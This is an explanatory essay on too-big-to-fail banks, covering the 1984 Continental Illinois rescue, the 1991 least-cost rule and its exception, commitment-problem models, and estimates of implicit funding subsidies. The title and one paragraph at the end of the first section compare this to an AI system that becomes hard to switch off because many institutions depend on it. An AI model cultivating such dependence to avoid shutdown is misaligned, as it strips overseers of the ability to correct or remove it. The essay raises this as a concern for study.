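# Too-big-to-fail banks, their implicit guarantees, and the comparison with AI that is costly to remove

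## What too big to fail means and how it became policy

A firm is too big to fail when its disorderly failure would do so much damage that people expect a government to prevent it. The phrase, used mostly about banks, became common in the United States after 1984, when federal agencies rescued Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets. It became common again with the financial crisis of 2008. People who use it often conflate the claims that large banks benefited from an expected rescue, that they sought this protection, and that no government could take it away. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a bank can benefit from protection it never asked for, and a government can sometimes withdraw protection that a bank worked hard to get.

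### A bank in miniature

A hypothetical small bank has $90 in loans and $10 in cash. It owes $50 to ordinary depositors, whose money a public insurer covers, and $44 to uninsured creditors, which are companies, other banks and money-market investors whose deposits and loans the insurance does not cover. The remaining $6 belongs to the owners and is the bank's capital, the gap between what it owns and what it owes. Losses on loans reduce capital first. If borrowers default on $4 of loans, capital shrinks to $2 and the bank can still repay everyone. If they default on $10, the bank has $90 of assets against $94 of debts. The insurer makes the insured depositors whole, while the uninsured creditors face a loss.

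Uninsured creditors rarely wait for that to happen, because much of what they lend falls due within days or weeks and they can decline to renew it. Suppose the bank's loans are sound, but a false rumour leads these creditors to withdraw the whole $44. The bank has $10 in cash and must quickly sell loans to raise the other $34. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $42.50 of loans and loses $8.50, which is more than all its capital, so the rumour bankrupts a sound bank. This is a run, and each lender has good reason to join it early because the first to ask get their money in full.

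Guarantees exist largely to stop runs. An explicit guarantee, such as American deposit insurance, is written into a law or contract. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency that banks fund through premiums, covered deposits up to $100,000 in 1984 and covers them up to $250,000 now. An implicit guarantee is lenders' expectation that a government will cover a firm's debts even though no law or contract requires it to. This expectation can affect a bank's borrowing costs. A bank pays a higher interest rate than the government does, and the difference is its credit spread, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If safe government debt pays 5 percent and a bank borrows at 6 percent, its spread is 100 basis points. A lender who expects a rescue will accept a smaller spread.

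A bailout is public support that keeps a failing firm going and spares at least some of its creditors losses. Resolution is a legal procedure by which an authority closes or restructures a failing bank while its essential services continue. In the United States, the FDIC takes control of a failed bank as its receiver and resolves it administratively instead of through ordinary bankruptcy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains. The FDIC may pay off the insured depositors and sell what is left, or find another bank to take over the deposits. A resolution can include a bailout of depositors, as when an agency closes a bank, wipes out its owners and then pays its uninsured depositors in full.

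### Continental Illinois

According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”*, a chapter of the agency's history of the 1980s banking crises, Continental's managers set out in the mid-1970s to make the bank one of the country's largest commercial lenders, and they succeeded. Between 1976 and 1981, its domestic lending to businesses grew from about $5 billion to more than $14 billion, much of it to oil and gas companies, and its total assets doubled. Its returns to shareholders were among the best of the ten largest American banks, and as late as March 1982 the rating agency Fitch kept its rating at AAA.

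Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank, failed in July 1982. It had made billions of dollars of speculative energy loans and sold most of them to bigger banks, including $1 billion to Continental. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, an employee in Continental's oil and gas division had warned in a memo that credit problems in the Penn Square loans might be going unnoticed, but her superiors largely ignored her. Latin American loans then went bad as well. By the first quarter of 1984, Continental had $2.3 billion of nonperforming loans, on which borrowers had fallen behind, compared with capital of about $1.8 billion at the end of 1983. A lender usually recovers something on such loans, so the bank was not necessarily insolvent, but it had little room for further losses.

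Continental's funding was weaker than its loans. Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental had few household deposits and relied on large short-term borrowings, increasingly from abroad. Insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities, compared with more than half for the miniature bank above.

Supervisors had expected much of this. According to William Greider's later account, which the FDIC history draws on, Federal Reserve Chairman Paul Volcker urged Continental's directors in 1982 to change the bank's management and lending policy, and they refused. William Isaac, then FDIC chairman, recalled the directors answering that such a step would destroy the bank and that the regulators would be blamed. This is one participant's recollection, and the bank had already made its worst loans. But if it is accurate, fear of the bank's collapse was protecting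 its managers two years before anyone spent public money on it.

The run on Continental began around May 7, 1984, when rumours of its bankruptcy spread among overseas depositors. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, took the unusual step of publicly denying that his agency had sought help for the bank. Withdrawals continued, and by May 11 Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve. Over the following weekend, sixteen large banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but this also failed to calm depositors. Continental lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History.

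On May 17 the authorities announced a temporary rescue. The FDIC and a group of commercial banks put in $2 billion through notes that ranked behind the bank's other debts. The interest rate was one percentage point above the rate on one-year Treasury bills, which was low for a bank in the middle of a run. Twenty-four banks agreed to lend more than $5.3 billion without collateral, and the Federal Reserve promised to meet any further need for cash. Most importantly, the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, regardless of the $100,000 insurance limit.

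After two months of searching, the agencies had found no willing buyer, and withdrawals continued. In July they settled on a permanent plan, under which the FDIC bought $4.5 billion of bad loans and put $1 billion of capital into the holding company that owned the bank, in return for 80 percent ownership.

Uninsured depositors and the bank's general creditors lost nothing. The holding company's bondholders, who had not lent to the bank, also lost nothing, because their contracts with the holding company kept the FDIC from putting its capital directly into the bank as it had wanted to. Shareholders lost nearly everything, keeping only the chance of some return if the FDIC's losses turned out small. The top managers and the directors lost their jobs. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, therefore describes the episode more precisely as a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC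 put its loss at about $1.1 billion, roughly 3 percent of Continental's assets, although Federal Reserve History notes that this probably understates the economic cost because it leaves out a return for the risk the government took.

The case for the rescue rested on the danger to other banks. Almost 2,300 banks, many of them small and Midwestern, kept money at Continental because it handled payments and other services for them. The FDIC calculated that 66 of them had more money there than their entire capital, and that another 113 had an amount equal to between half and all of their capital. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that the FDIC's count overstated the danger, because it left out both the insured $100,000 of each claim and whatever a liquidator would recover from Continental's assets. Isaac replied that he had never claimed all of these banks would fail. He expected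 a number of failures and losses of more than $1 billion, with the banks' funds frozen during a slow liquidation. Regulators also feared for larger banks. A week after the rescue, rumours about Manufacturers Hanover in New York cut its share price by 11 percent in a day.

Later researchers checked other banks' share prices for signs that investors had expected the trouble to spread, and found mixed and mostly weak evidence. This counts somewhat against the regulators, but not decisively, because investors who thought a rescue likely had no reason to sell, and nobody can observe the prices that would have followed a closure.

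### Eleven banks and a phrase

Congress held hearings that autumn. While discussing the eleven largest banks, the Comptroller, C. T. Conover, conceded that "we don't have a way right now" to manage the failure of the very largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney concluded at the hearing: "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." Accounts of Conover's testimony differ. According to the FDIC history, he said that regulators could not close one of the eleven and simply pay off its insured depositors, though he would have preferred otherwise. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the R Street Institute, reported that the government would not currently allow any of the eleven to fail. The first account is an admission that the authorities lacked a tool, while the second sounds like a policy. The second account stuck, and economists later used the episode to test what investors thought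 such protection was worth.

Little in the Continental package was new, except that the FDIC became the main shareholder. The phrase "too big to fail" had already appeared in the press, and Continental itself had received public capital in 1933 from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lending agency, because officials feared the bank's collapse would harm a large part of the country. Since 1950 the law had also let the FDIC keep a failing bank open, whatever the cost, if its board judged the bank "essential" to its community. The agency used that power five times between 1971 and 1980, the last time with a $325 million loan to First Pennsylvania, a $9 billion bank. In 1982 it promised to protect every depositor at Greenwich Savings Bank.

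The name "too big to fail" has never been quite accurate. Continental's owners and managers suffered much as they would have in a failure, and the FDIC history suggests that "too big to liquidate" is more accurate. Kathleen Day, a historian of American financial crises, told Marketplace (2023) that the term should be "too essential to fail", which emphasizes a bank's function rather than its size.

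Smaller banks were angry that Continental had been treated better than they were. In 1983 and 1984 the FDIC tested a "modified payoff", under which uninsured creditors of a failed bank received only the share of their money that the agency expected to recover from the bank's assets. It had used the method in 13 cases, most of them in March and April 1984, and hoped to extend it to banks of every size. The Continental rescue effectively ended the experiment. A House study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985) concluded that regulators had decided not to let big banks fail, and that this put other banks at a disadvantage in raising money.

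Later failures show the same pattern. Between 1986 and 1991, failed banks where the FDIC paid off only insured depositors had average assets of about $65 million, compared with about $200 million for those where it protected all depositors. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, since larger banks were also easier to sell, and a sale usually protected all depositors.

### The 1991 law and its exception

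The policy lasted into the 1990s. In January 1991, when the insurance fund was running low, the FDIC protected all depositors at the three banks of the Bank of New England group, which had $21.9 billion in assets. Some members of Congress wanted to forbid protecting uninsured depositors, while most regulators wanted to keep some discretion. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that some large banks could fail with losses to uninsured depositors and little disruption, but that in other cases the government would have to protect everyone.

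The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) was a compromise. Its main rule, least-cost resolution, requires the FDIC to meet its obligation to insured depositors by whichever method costs the insurance fund least, and forbids it to add to the fund's losses by protecting anyone else. The act also discouraged the Federal Reserve from keeping a failing bank open. If the Fed leaves a loan outstanding for more than five days to a bank with almost no capital left, it becomes liable for the extra cost to the FDIC.

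Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19 percent of bank failures and assistance cases from 1986 through 1991, and in 62 percent from 1992 through 1994. But no very large bank failed in those later years, so the figures only show how the rule worked on banks that few people had thought too big to fail.

For the others Congress wrote in a systemic risk exception. As it now stands in the U.S. Code, the FDIC may set the least-cost rule aside only after these approvals:

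1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board of directors vote to recommend it in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors do the same.
3. The Secretary of the Treasury, after consulting the President, determines that following the least-cost rule "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that the proposed action would avoid or soften them.

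The FDIC must also recover any loss through a special charge on the banking industry. The Treasury Secretary must document the decision and notify two congressional committees within three days, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, must review it. In 2010, Congress limited the exception to banks already in FDIC receivership, which ruled out propping up an open bank as the agencies had done with Continental. Under a 2026 housing law, the failed bank's regulator must also report to Congress on how it had supervised the bank, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law took effect on July 11, 2026, without the President's signature, according to Mondaq's *21st Century ROAD To Housing Act Becomes Law* (2026).

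These conditions slow the approval of a rescue and make it easier to hold someone responsible for it, but they do not make a rescue impossible, and Congress did not intend them to. The economist Larry Wall, who studied the act in 1993, judged that it had substantially reduced the likelihood of large bailouts. The government did not use the exception for seventeen years, then invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009 and once more in 2023.

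In the 1984 rescue of Continental, the bank's owners lost their money and its managers lost their jobs. Regulators kept the bank open because they feared what closing it would do to everyone else, including 66 small banks that had more than their whole capital at Continental. Writers on AI cite this history as an example of a system protected by the harm its removal would do to others. If hospitals, companies and public agencies come to run their daily work on a single AI system, anyone who wants to switch it off will have to consider the harm to them, as the regulators did with the small banks.

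## Why governments rescue banks they said they would let fail

The fear that led regulators to save Continental Illinois makes it hard for any government to keep a promise to let a bank fail, even if everyone agrees beforehand that the promise is a good idea.

### How one failure harms others

A failed bank first harms its creditors, because it cannot pay them in full. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (Egressy and Wattenhofer, 2021) gives an example of a bank that has 5 in cash, expects 4 from a second bank and owes 5 to each of two others. Even if the second bank pays, the first is 1 short. One of its creditors can absorb the loss, but the other fails and causes the second bank to fail too. The second bank then cannot pay the 4 it owes, which increases the first bank's shortfall. A payment of 1 to the right bank at the start would have saved all three failing banks.

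Forced sales spread losses to banks that lent nothing to the failed one. A low price, like the miniature bank's 80 cents on the dollar, reduces what every other bank could get for similar loans. The best buyers are usually other banks, which know how to manage and collect loans. In a general crisis those banks have no money to spend, so the loans go to outsiders who are less able to manage and collect them. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) cites Christopher James's study of American bank failures from 1985 to mid-1988, which found that selling a failed bank to one still operating preserved value that was lost when the FDIC liquidated a bank.

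A bank's failure also gives lenders information about similar banks. When a bank collapses because of bad oil loans, lenders may demand more interest from other banks with oil loans or start a run on them, even if those banks had no dealings with the failed one.

A failed bank's customers can suffer even if every creditor is eventually repaid in full. A company cannot pay its staff while its account is frozen, and a business that has borrowed from one bank for twenty years has to persuade a new lender that knows nothing about it. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, cite disruption to payments and credit as a reason authorities are especially tempted to rescue large retail banks.

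### Why size is a poor measure

This harm tends to grow with a bank's size, but two banks of the same size can do very different amounts of it. One bank with $100 billion in assets might take insured deposits from households and hold government bonds, so a rival could take over its accounts in a weekend. Another bank of the same size might process payments for hundreds of small banks and borrow most of its money from large ones, so its failure would do far more damage. Continental, which had many small client banks, was only the seventh-largest bank in the United States. The official international score for large banks therefore counts interconnection and a lack of substitutes as well as size.

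A government can avoid a bailout if a healthy bank buys the failing one and continues its services. But the largest bank in a country may have no rival rich enough to buy it, and in a general crisis even a small bank may find no buyer. Debt also matters, because a bank with little capital can fail after small losses. The economists Cochrane and Seru suggest "too leveraged to fail" to summarize current American policy, since governments now also rescue small companies and their creditors.

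### A promise that nobody believes

Suppose a government promises never to rescue a bank. If the bank's owners and lenders believe the promise, they are careful, and the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. A failure would cost the country 100, so the expected cost is 2 a year. If they expect a rescue, the bank takes more risk and its chance of failing rises to 10 percent. A rescue costs 30, so the expected cost is 3 a year. The government therefore does better if the owners and lenders believe its promise.

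But suppose the bank fails anyway. The government can now pay 30 or let the country lose 100, so it pays 30. The owners and lenders can work this out in advance, so they never believe the promise. The bank takes the larger risk, and the country bears the expected cost of 3.

A government gains by promising not to rescue banks, but once a bank is about to fail, the government gains by breaking that promise. This is called the commitment problem. Banks respond by taking greater risks because they expect others to bear part of the loss, which is known as moral hazard. In 1873, Walter Bagehot discussed the moral hazard of rescuing failed banks. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general form of the commitment problem, which they called time inconsistency, in which a government's best plan in advance is no longer its best choice when the time comes to act.

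The result in this example depends on how much the bank changes its behaviour when it expects a rescue. If the chance of failure rose only to 5 percent, the expected cost of rescues would be 1.5, and the government would do better to announce them openly. With these numbers, a promise of no rescue is worth making only if expecting a rescue would push the chance of failure above about 6.7 percent.

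Real costs are harder to estimate. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite one estimate that banking crises over the preceding 25 years had cost countries 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP in lost output, and another that countries spent 12.8 percent of GDP cleaning up their banking systems. These figures cannot simply replace the 100 and the 30, because governments often intervened in such crises, and the lost output is what remained despite their efforts. A rescue can also cost less than it first appears to, because governments sometimes make a profit on the shares they buy in failing banks (Siegert and Willison, 2015, *Estimating the extent of the ‘too big to fail’ problem*).

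In their 2004 book *Too Big to Fail*, Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and his colleague Ron Feldman argued that lenders would keep expecting rescues for as long as officials had strong reasons to grant them. They concluded that officials should prepare for the failure of a large bank and limit the losses it could pass on to other banks and through the payment system. In the example, lenders would start to believe the promise once a failure cost less than the 30 needed for a rescue.

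### When banks fail together

The example has only one bank. Acharya and Yorulmazer studied two, each of which chooses one of two industries to lend to. A bank's loans either pay in full or pay nothing. If one bank fails, the survivor buys it at a discount. If both fail, only outsiders, who run banks less well, can buy them. The regulator then rescues both banks if the value lost by selling to outsiders is greater than the cost of giving up the sale proceeds, which would have helped to repay insured depositors.

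The banks know this when they choose which industries to lend to. Suppose each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they lend to different industries and fail independently, both fail 1 percent of the time. If they lend to the same industry and always succeed or fail together, both fail 10 percent of the time. Neither bank is more likely to fail than before, but a crisis that the regulator cannot solve with a sale is ten times as likely.

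The banks choose the same industry if their owners gain more from being rescued together than from surviving alone and buying a failed rival cheaply. Say the cheap purchase is worth 24 to the survivor's owners, and the future profits of a rescued bank are worth 60. Owners who keep all of the rescued bank will prefer to fail together. The regulator can remove that preference by taking at least 60 percent of the shares, which leaves the owners 24 or less. But owners with too small a stake have little reason to run the bank well. If they need to keep half the shares, their stake is worth 30, and the banks still choose the same industry. The regulator might then threaten to sell both banks to outsiders, but the threat fails for the same reason as the promise of no rescue.

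Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too many to fail" problem, and in their model it affects small banks more than large ones. A large bank can expect a rescue whether or not a small bank fails too, and if only the small bank fails, the large one can buy it. The small bank cannot afford to buy the large one and gets a rescue only if both fail, so it has reason to copy the large bank's lending. Regional American banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This fits the model, but managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, so the pattern alone does not show that the banks were trying to secure a rescue.

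Farhi and Tirole reach a similar result by looking at how much banks borrow for short periods. Short-term debt lets a bank grow faster but leaves it needing new money if a crisis comes. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone. A cut also does harm, because it makes poor investments profitable elsewhere and encourages risk-taking later, and this harm is the same however many banks are in trouble. Suppose the harm amounts to 50 and keeping each troubled bank in business is worth 10. The central bank will then cut rates to help eight banks but not three. If eight banks are reckless, a cautious one has given up profits to protect itself against a crisis that the central bank was going to ease anyway. Each bank therefore has more reason to take the risk as more of the others take it.

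Farhi and Tirole also allow for direct payments to troubled banks, which would let a government leave everyone else out. They assume that officials sometimes mistake a healthy bank for a troubled one, so some of the money is wasted. Low interest rates therefore remain part of the best rescue, and banks still have reason to copy one another.

In Farhi and Tirole's basic model, breaking up large banks would achieve nothing, because ten small banks with the same short-term debts need the same help as one large bank. A break-up could help if the failure of a large bank did more damage per dollar invested than the failure of small ones, or brought more media pressure for a rescue. Both seem likely in practice, so the result is better read as a warning that a break-up is not enough. Farhi and Tirole propose limiting short-term debt, or equivalently making banks hold enough cash and easily sold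 assets to survive a crisis. If enforcing the rule is costly, regulators should start with the banks they would be most tempted to rescue.

### Limits on debt and size

The economists V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe also favour rules that apply before a crisis. Lenders often discipline a firm's managers with the threat of bankruptcy. Once the firm is in trouble, though, both sides may gain by renegotiating, and if they always do, the threat has no effect. Chari and Kehoe (2009) argue in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation* that the temptation to renegotiate is stronger for a government than for private lenders, because a government also cares about the harm that forced sales do to other firms. In their 2013 version of the paper, limiting a firm's debt relative to its value removes the government's reason to step in, so the policy does not depend on people believing a promise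 not to.

Chari and Kehoe (2016), in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*, later considered whether an orderly procedure for imposing losses on creditors would be enough. They accept that it would address the harm from bailout taxes and from subsidies to creditors, but argue that firms would still borrow too much and grow too large. Cochrane (2016), in *Chari and Kehoe on bailouts*, explains that how far regulators intervene depends on the total losses that threatened bankruptcies would cause, and no single firm considers what it adds to that total. Chari and Kehoe therefore propose a cap on debt relative to equity and a tax on size that reflects the harm a firm's growth does to others. They also object that an orderly procedure leaves too much to regulators' discretion.

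A tax on size is compatible with Farhi and Tirole's finding that breaking up banks does not help, because a tax can reduce the total amount of business that financial firms do, while a break-up only divides the same business among more firms. Setting the tax is a harder problem for Chari and Kehoe, because a bank's size is a poor guide to the damage its failure would do.

### Reputation and deliberate ambiguity

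A government might refuse one rescue so that lenders believe it next time. In the earlier example, refusing costs the country 100 instead of 30, an extra 70. If lenders believe the government from then on, the expected yearly cost falls from 3 to 2. At an interest rate of 5 percent, saving 1 a year forever is worth only 20 today, so the government still rescues the bank. Refusing is worthwhile only if the interest rate is below about 1.4 percent.

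Farhi and Tirole find the same pattern in a model in which banks do not know whether the central banker is tough or willing to rescue them. A central banker who would like to rescue them may refuse in order to appear tough, but only when the rescue is worth less than the reputation it would destroy. Reputation is therefore less likely to prevent a rescue when the failure is large. Officials may also care little about a reputation that will mostly benefit their successors. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on 21 large emerging economies which found that governments delayed announcing bank failures around elections.

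Lenders pay attention to what governments do. A study reviewed by Siegert and Willison found that large American financial firms' credit spreads fell relative to those of other firms after the government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and rose after it let Lehman Brothers fail. But any credibility gained by letting Lehman fail did not last, because governments saw the consequences and supported other large institutions.

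Another approach, which central bankers have long used, is to refuse to say which banks they would save. They hope this policy, known as constructive ambiguity, will keep every bank's lenders cautious. It may work for a medium-sized bank, where the costs of failure and rescue are close. It does little to keep lenders cautious about a bank whose failure would cost 100 and whose rescue would cost 30, because they can predict a rescue however vague officials are. Ambiguity may therefore increase the largest banks' advantage over smaller ones. In a crisis, it also gives creditors who are unsure of a rescue a reason to run.

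The best argument for ambiguity is that banks can exploit a rule they know. In another of Egressy and Wattenhofer's examples, a central bank follows a published rule and would rescue one bank directly, at a cost of 1. Before the central bank can act, that bank borrows 1 from another bank and promises to repay 2. Rescuing the borrower directly now costs 2, and the central bank does better to spend the 2 on a third bank that owes the borrower money. The borrower and the lender each end up 1 richer, and the central bank 1 poorer.

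A government can also be open about how it will choose which banks to rescue. *Let the Worst One Fail*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, accepts that a government cannot refuse to put money into a collapsing banking system, but notes that it can decide which banks get the money. If it supports the best performers and closes the worst or merges them into others, each bank has a reason to avoid coming last. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to rescue no one, because most of the system survives. It is weakest against a bank whose services nobody else could supply.

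### Saving the banks around the largest one

Even when a government must stop the damage from spreading, it may not have to rescue the largest bank directly. Egressy and Wattenhofer show this with an example in which a large bank has 34 units of its own assets and owes 50. Three smaller banks owe it money, and none can pay in full. A bank that fails loses half its assets to legal fees, hurried sales and other bankruptcy costs.

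| Smaller bank | Has | Owes the large bank | Pays if it fails | Cost of saving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| V | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| W | 7 | 10 | 3.5 | 3 |

If all three smaller banks fail, the large bank receives 7 from them. It then has 41 to pay debts of 50, so rescuing it directly costs 9. Saving all three instead costs 6, and they then pay the large bank enough to keep it solvent. Saving just V and W is cheapest, at 4. They pay the 14 they owe in full, U fails and pays 2, and the large bank has the 50 it needs.

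The indirect rescue saves money only because it avoids bankruptcy costs. For instance, giving 3 to W raises W's payment to the large bank by 6.5, because the 3.5 that would have been lost in W's bankruptcy is paid too. If bankruptcy cost nothing, each unit given to a smaller bank would raise its payment by only one unit, and the indirect rescue would be no cheaper than a direct one.

In a second example, the best course is to let the largest bank fail. Rescuing it would cost 100 and mainly benefit a creditor that can survive losing its loan. The central bank can instead spend 5 to save five smaller banks further along the chain. Egressy and Wattenhofer admit that real networks would not look like these examples. But the examples show that a government can sometimes protect the firms that depend on a bank without protecting the bank.

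It can also be hard to work out which banks to save. Egressy and Wattenhofer prove that for several reasonable goals, such as saving as many banks as possible on a fixed budget, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a practical time. They add that the calculation may be manageable if it covers only a few major banks. Even then, regulators would need to know who owes what to whom. That can be hard to establish, as other banks' exposure to Continental was still in dispute after its rescue.

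## How an expected rescue lowers borrowing costs

Lenders who expect a government to rescue a bank charge it less interest. The bank's funding advantage is the part of its lower borrowing cost that comes from this expectation. Banks don't report it in their accounts because nobody can observe the rate they would have paid if lenders had expected no rescue. Economists have to estimate that rate, and their figures for the funding advantage of the largest American financial firms range from zero to more than $170 billion in a single year.

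### The price of a likely rescue

Suppose an investor lends $1 million to each of 100 banks for a year. Each bank has a 2 percent chance of failing, and a lender to a failed bank loses 60 percent of the loan. On average two banks fail and the investor loses $1.2 million, or 1.2 percent of the $100 million lent. To match the return on safe government debt, the investor has to charge an interest rate about 1.2 percentage points higher than that debt pays, a credit spread of 120 basis points.

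Now suppose lenders believe that a government would rescue a failing bank three times out of four and repay its creditors in full. The investor expects to lose money in only a quarter of failures, so the average loss falls to $300,000 and the spread to 30 basis points. If p is the yearly chance that a bank fails, L is the share of a loan that its lenders lose without a rescue, and g is the chance of a rescue once the bank is failing, then:

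spread ≈ p × L × (1 − g)

The funding advantage is the difference between this spread and the one lenders would charge if g were zero, which comes to p × L × g. In the example it is 90 basis points, which would save a bank with $500 billion of uninsured debt $4.5 billion a year. The formula gives a slightly low figure, because a lender to a failed bank loses interest as well as principal. If safe debt pays 5 percent, the exact spread without a rescue is about 128 basis points.

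Elliott (2014) gives a milder example in *Implicit Subsidies for Very Large Banks*, a primer for the Brookings Institution. If a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing, its lenders would lose 40 percent in a failure without a rescue, and the chance of a rescue is 75 percent, the expected rescue lowers its borrowing costs by 30 basis points. Even a 1 percent chance of failure is high for a bank and would normally go with a junk credit rating. Lenders who think a bank cannot fail have no reason to charge it less because of public support, so a large bank's advantage should be small in quiet years, even if lenders are sure it would be rescued.

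An expected rescue also limits how much a bank's borrowing costs rise when it takes more risk. In the formula, if p doubles to 4 percent, the spread of a bank with no hope of rescue rises from 120 to 240 basis points, while the spread of the protected bank rises from 30 to 60. On $500 billion of debt, the extra risk costs the first bank $6 billion a year and the second $1.5 billion. The protected bank's advantage grows from 90 basis points to 180, so the guarantee is worth more when the bank is riskier. Researchers therefore look for evidence of an implicit guarantee in whether large banks pay less than their risk would justify and whether their rates rise less when their risk rises.

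### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is the premium that lenders demand for bearing losses in bad times. Banks tend to fail in crises, when their lenders have often lost money elsewhere and would miss each dollar more. If lenders count a dollar lost in a crisis as $1.50, the spread is 180 basis points without a rescue and 45 with a likely rescue, so the advantage is 135 basis points instead of 90. Investors may therefore value a guarantee at well above the average amount the government will pay out on it.

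This reasoning assumes that a rescue is just as likely in a deep crisis as in a mild one, but a weak government may be short of money just when a bank's creditors need the rescue. Makinen, Sarno and Zinna, in *Risky Bank Guarantees*, studied bank returns in 15 countries from 2004 to 2018 and found that investors demanded a premium for relying on implicit guarantees. The premium was closely tied to the risk of the government's own debt and did not exist in countries that investors regard as safe havens.

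The formula also leaves out how easily a bond can be resold. Investors accept a lower return on a bond they can resell quickly, and large banks issue big batches of bonds that trade often. Part of any gap in borrowing costs between large and small banks therefore comes from easier resale and would remain if nobody expected a rescue. The formula also treats a rescue as complete, although a government may protect depositors and let bondholders take losses. It treats the bank's risk as fixed, although a bank that expects a rescue may take more risk.

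### Investors' reaction to the 1984 testimony

Researchers can avoid these problems by watching prices when news about rescues arrives, since a bank has the same loans and managers the day after a newspaper story as the day before. This method, called an event study, measures how far security prices moved on the news beyond what the market explains. If a bank's shares would normally have risen by 1 percent with the market that day but rose by 2.3 percent, the abnormal gain is 1.3 percentage points.

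O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, applied this method to Comptroller Conover's testimony about the eleven largest American banks. They used the next day's Wall Street Journal story as the event, because the newswire's account of the hearing had left out his remark about those banks. Siegert and Willison report that shares of the banks the story implied were safe rose by 1.3 percent. Banks outside the group lost value, and the effects varied with a bank's solvency and size. O'Hara and Shaw also concluded that investors were reacting to the policy the Journal described, which was not the one Conover had intended. An implicit guarantee consists only of lenders' expectations, so a newspaper's interpretation of an official's words could change its value.

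The 1.3 percent measures only a change in expectations, so the full value of protection was probably higher. Investors had seen the government rescue Continental in May and may already have expected the same treatment for other large banks. Continental's own share price did not move on the day of the story, perhaps because the government had already saved the bank and investors learned nothing new about it. Eleven share prices on one day are weak evidence for any exact figure.

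Shareholders gained even though a rescue mainly protects creditors. Siegert and Willison suggest two reasons. Cheaper debt raises a bank's profits, unless the bank passes the saving on to customers or staff. A rescue may also preserve some shareholder value that a closure would have wiped out. The first reason is more likely here, because Continental's shareholders had just lost nearly everything.

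Morgan and Stiroh (2005), in *Too Big to Fail after All These Years*, used bond data to study the same episode. Banks were in poor shape in the mid-1980s, and rating agencies were downgrading them. In the nine quarters after the testimony, the ratings of the eleven banks fell by about 1.1 notches, compared with 2.2 notches for other banks. The eleven banks' bond yields also fell by 32 basis points relative to the others, but yields varied so much that this could have been chance.

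The stronger result concerns the second sign of a guarantee. Before the testimony, a one-notch downgrade added 14.5 basis points to a bank's spread, whether or not the bank was among the eleven. Afterwards, it added 40 basis points for other banks but only 15 for the eleven. Lenders had become much more alert to risk, except at the banks they thought the government would save.

Morgan and Stiroh found that this difference persisted after the 1991 law requiring least-cost resolution, which should have ended it. Between 1993 and 1998, the spreads of the eleven banks and their successors still responded less to ratings than those of other banks did. In a 1996 study of American banks' subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other debts, Flannery and Sorescu found that spreads did not reflect a bank's risk in the early 1980s but did by 1991. Both results can be true if lenders became more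 careful about banks in general but remained less careful about the largest.

### Comparing the bonds of large and small firms

An event study shows how expectations changed on one occasion. To track the advantage from year to year, researchers compare what large and small firms pay to borrow. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2013), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, assembled about 84,000 monthly observations on the bonds of 567 financial firms between 1990 and 2011. They excluded bonds with complicated features, such as a right to convert them into shares, and measured each remaining bond's spread over a Treasury bond of the same maturity. They then estimated how much less the largest tenth of firms paid, after allowing for differences in the bonds and in the firms' profits, debts and risk.

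Their main measure of risk is distance to default, which compares the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts with the usual swings in the value of its assets. A firm with assets of 110 and debts of 100 has a cushion of 10. It is two swings away from default if its assets typically gain or lose 5 in a year, and one swing away if they typically gain or lose 10.

The largest firms paid about 24 basis points less to borrow on average, and more than 100 less in 2009. Firms just below the top tenth had no reliable advantage, as one would expect if lenders thought a government would save only the very largest. Among the largest firms, the effect was clear for banks but weak for insurers and securities dealers. Acharya and colleagues multiplied each year's advantage by the firms' uninsured liabilities and estimated a subsidy of about $30 billion a year on average and more than $170 billion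 in 2009. The average advantage depends somewhat on the years included. Reviewers of other versions of the study report 20 basis points for 1990–2010 and 30 for 1990–2012.

The dollar totals depend on the weaker assumption that all uninsured liabilities get the same discount as bonds. Large banks also borrow heavily for short periods against collateral, and a lender with good collateral has little need for a rescue. Araten and Turner, whose work Siegert and Willison review, averaged across many types of funding and found that the biggest American bank groups had a funding advantage of only 9 basis points between 2002 and 2011. The advantage was 15 basis points when they left out overnight loans between banks and one form of collateralized lending.

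Comparing borrowing costs by firm size can mislead because large firms may be safer for reasons the researchers have not measured. Acharya and colleagues found that bigger financial firms were somewhat safer overall, but that those in the top tenth were not. In their data, the largest firms' spreads fell by more than 100 basis points relative to other firms' within days of the Bear Stearns rescue, and rose by more than 100 within days of Lehman Brothers' failure. Economies of scale are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain these movements. Lehman's collapse may have hurt some large firms directly, but the results were similar when the researchers accounted for whether a firm had declared direct exposure to Lehman in the following weeks.

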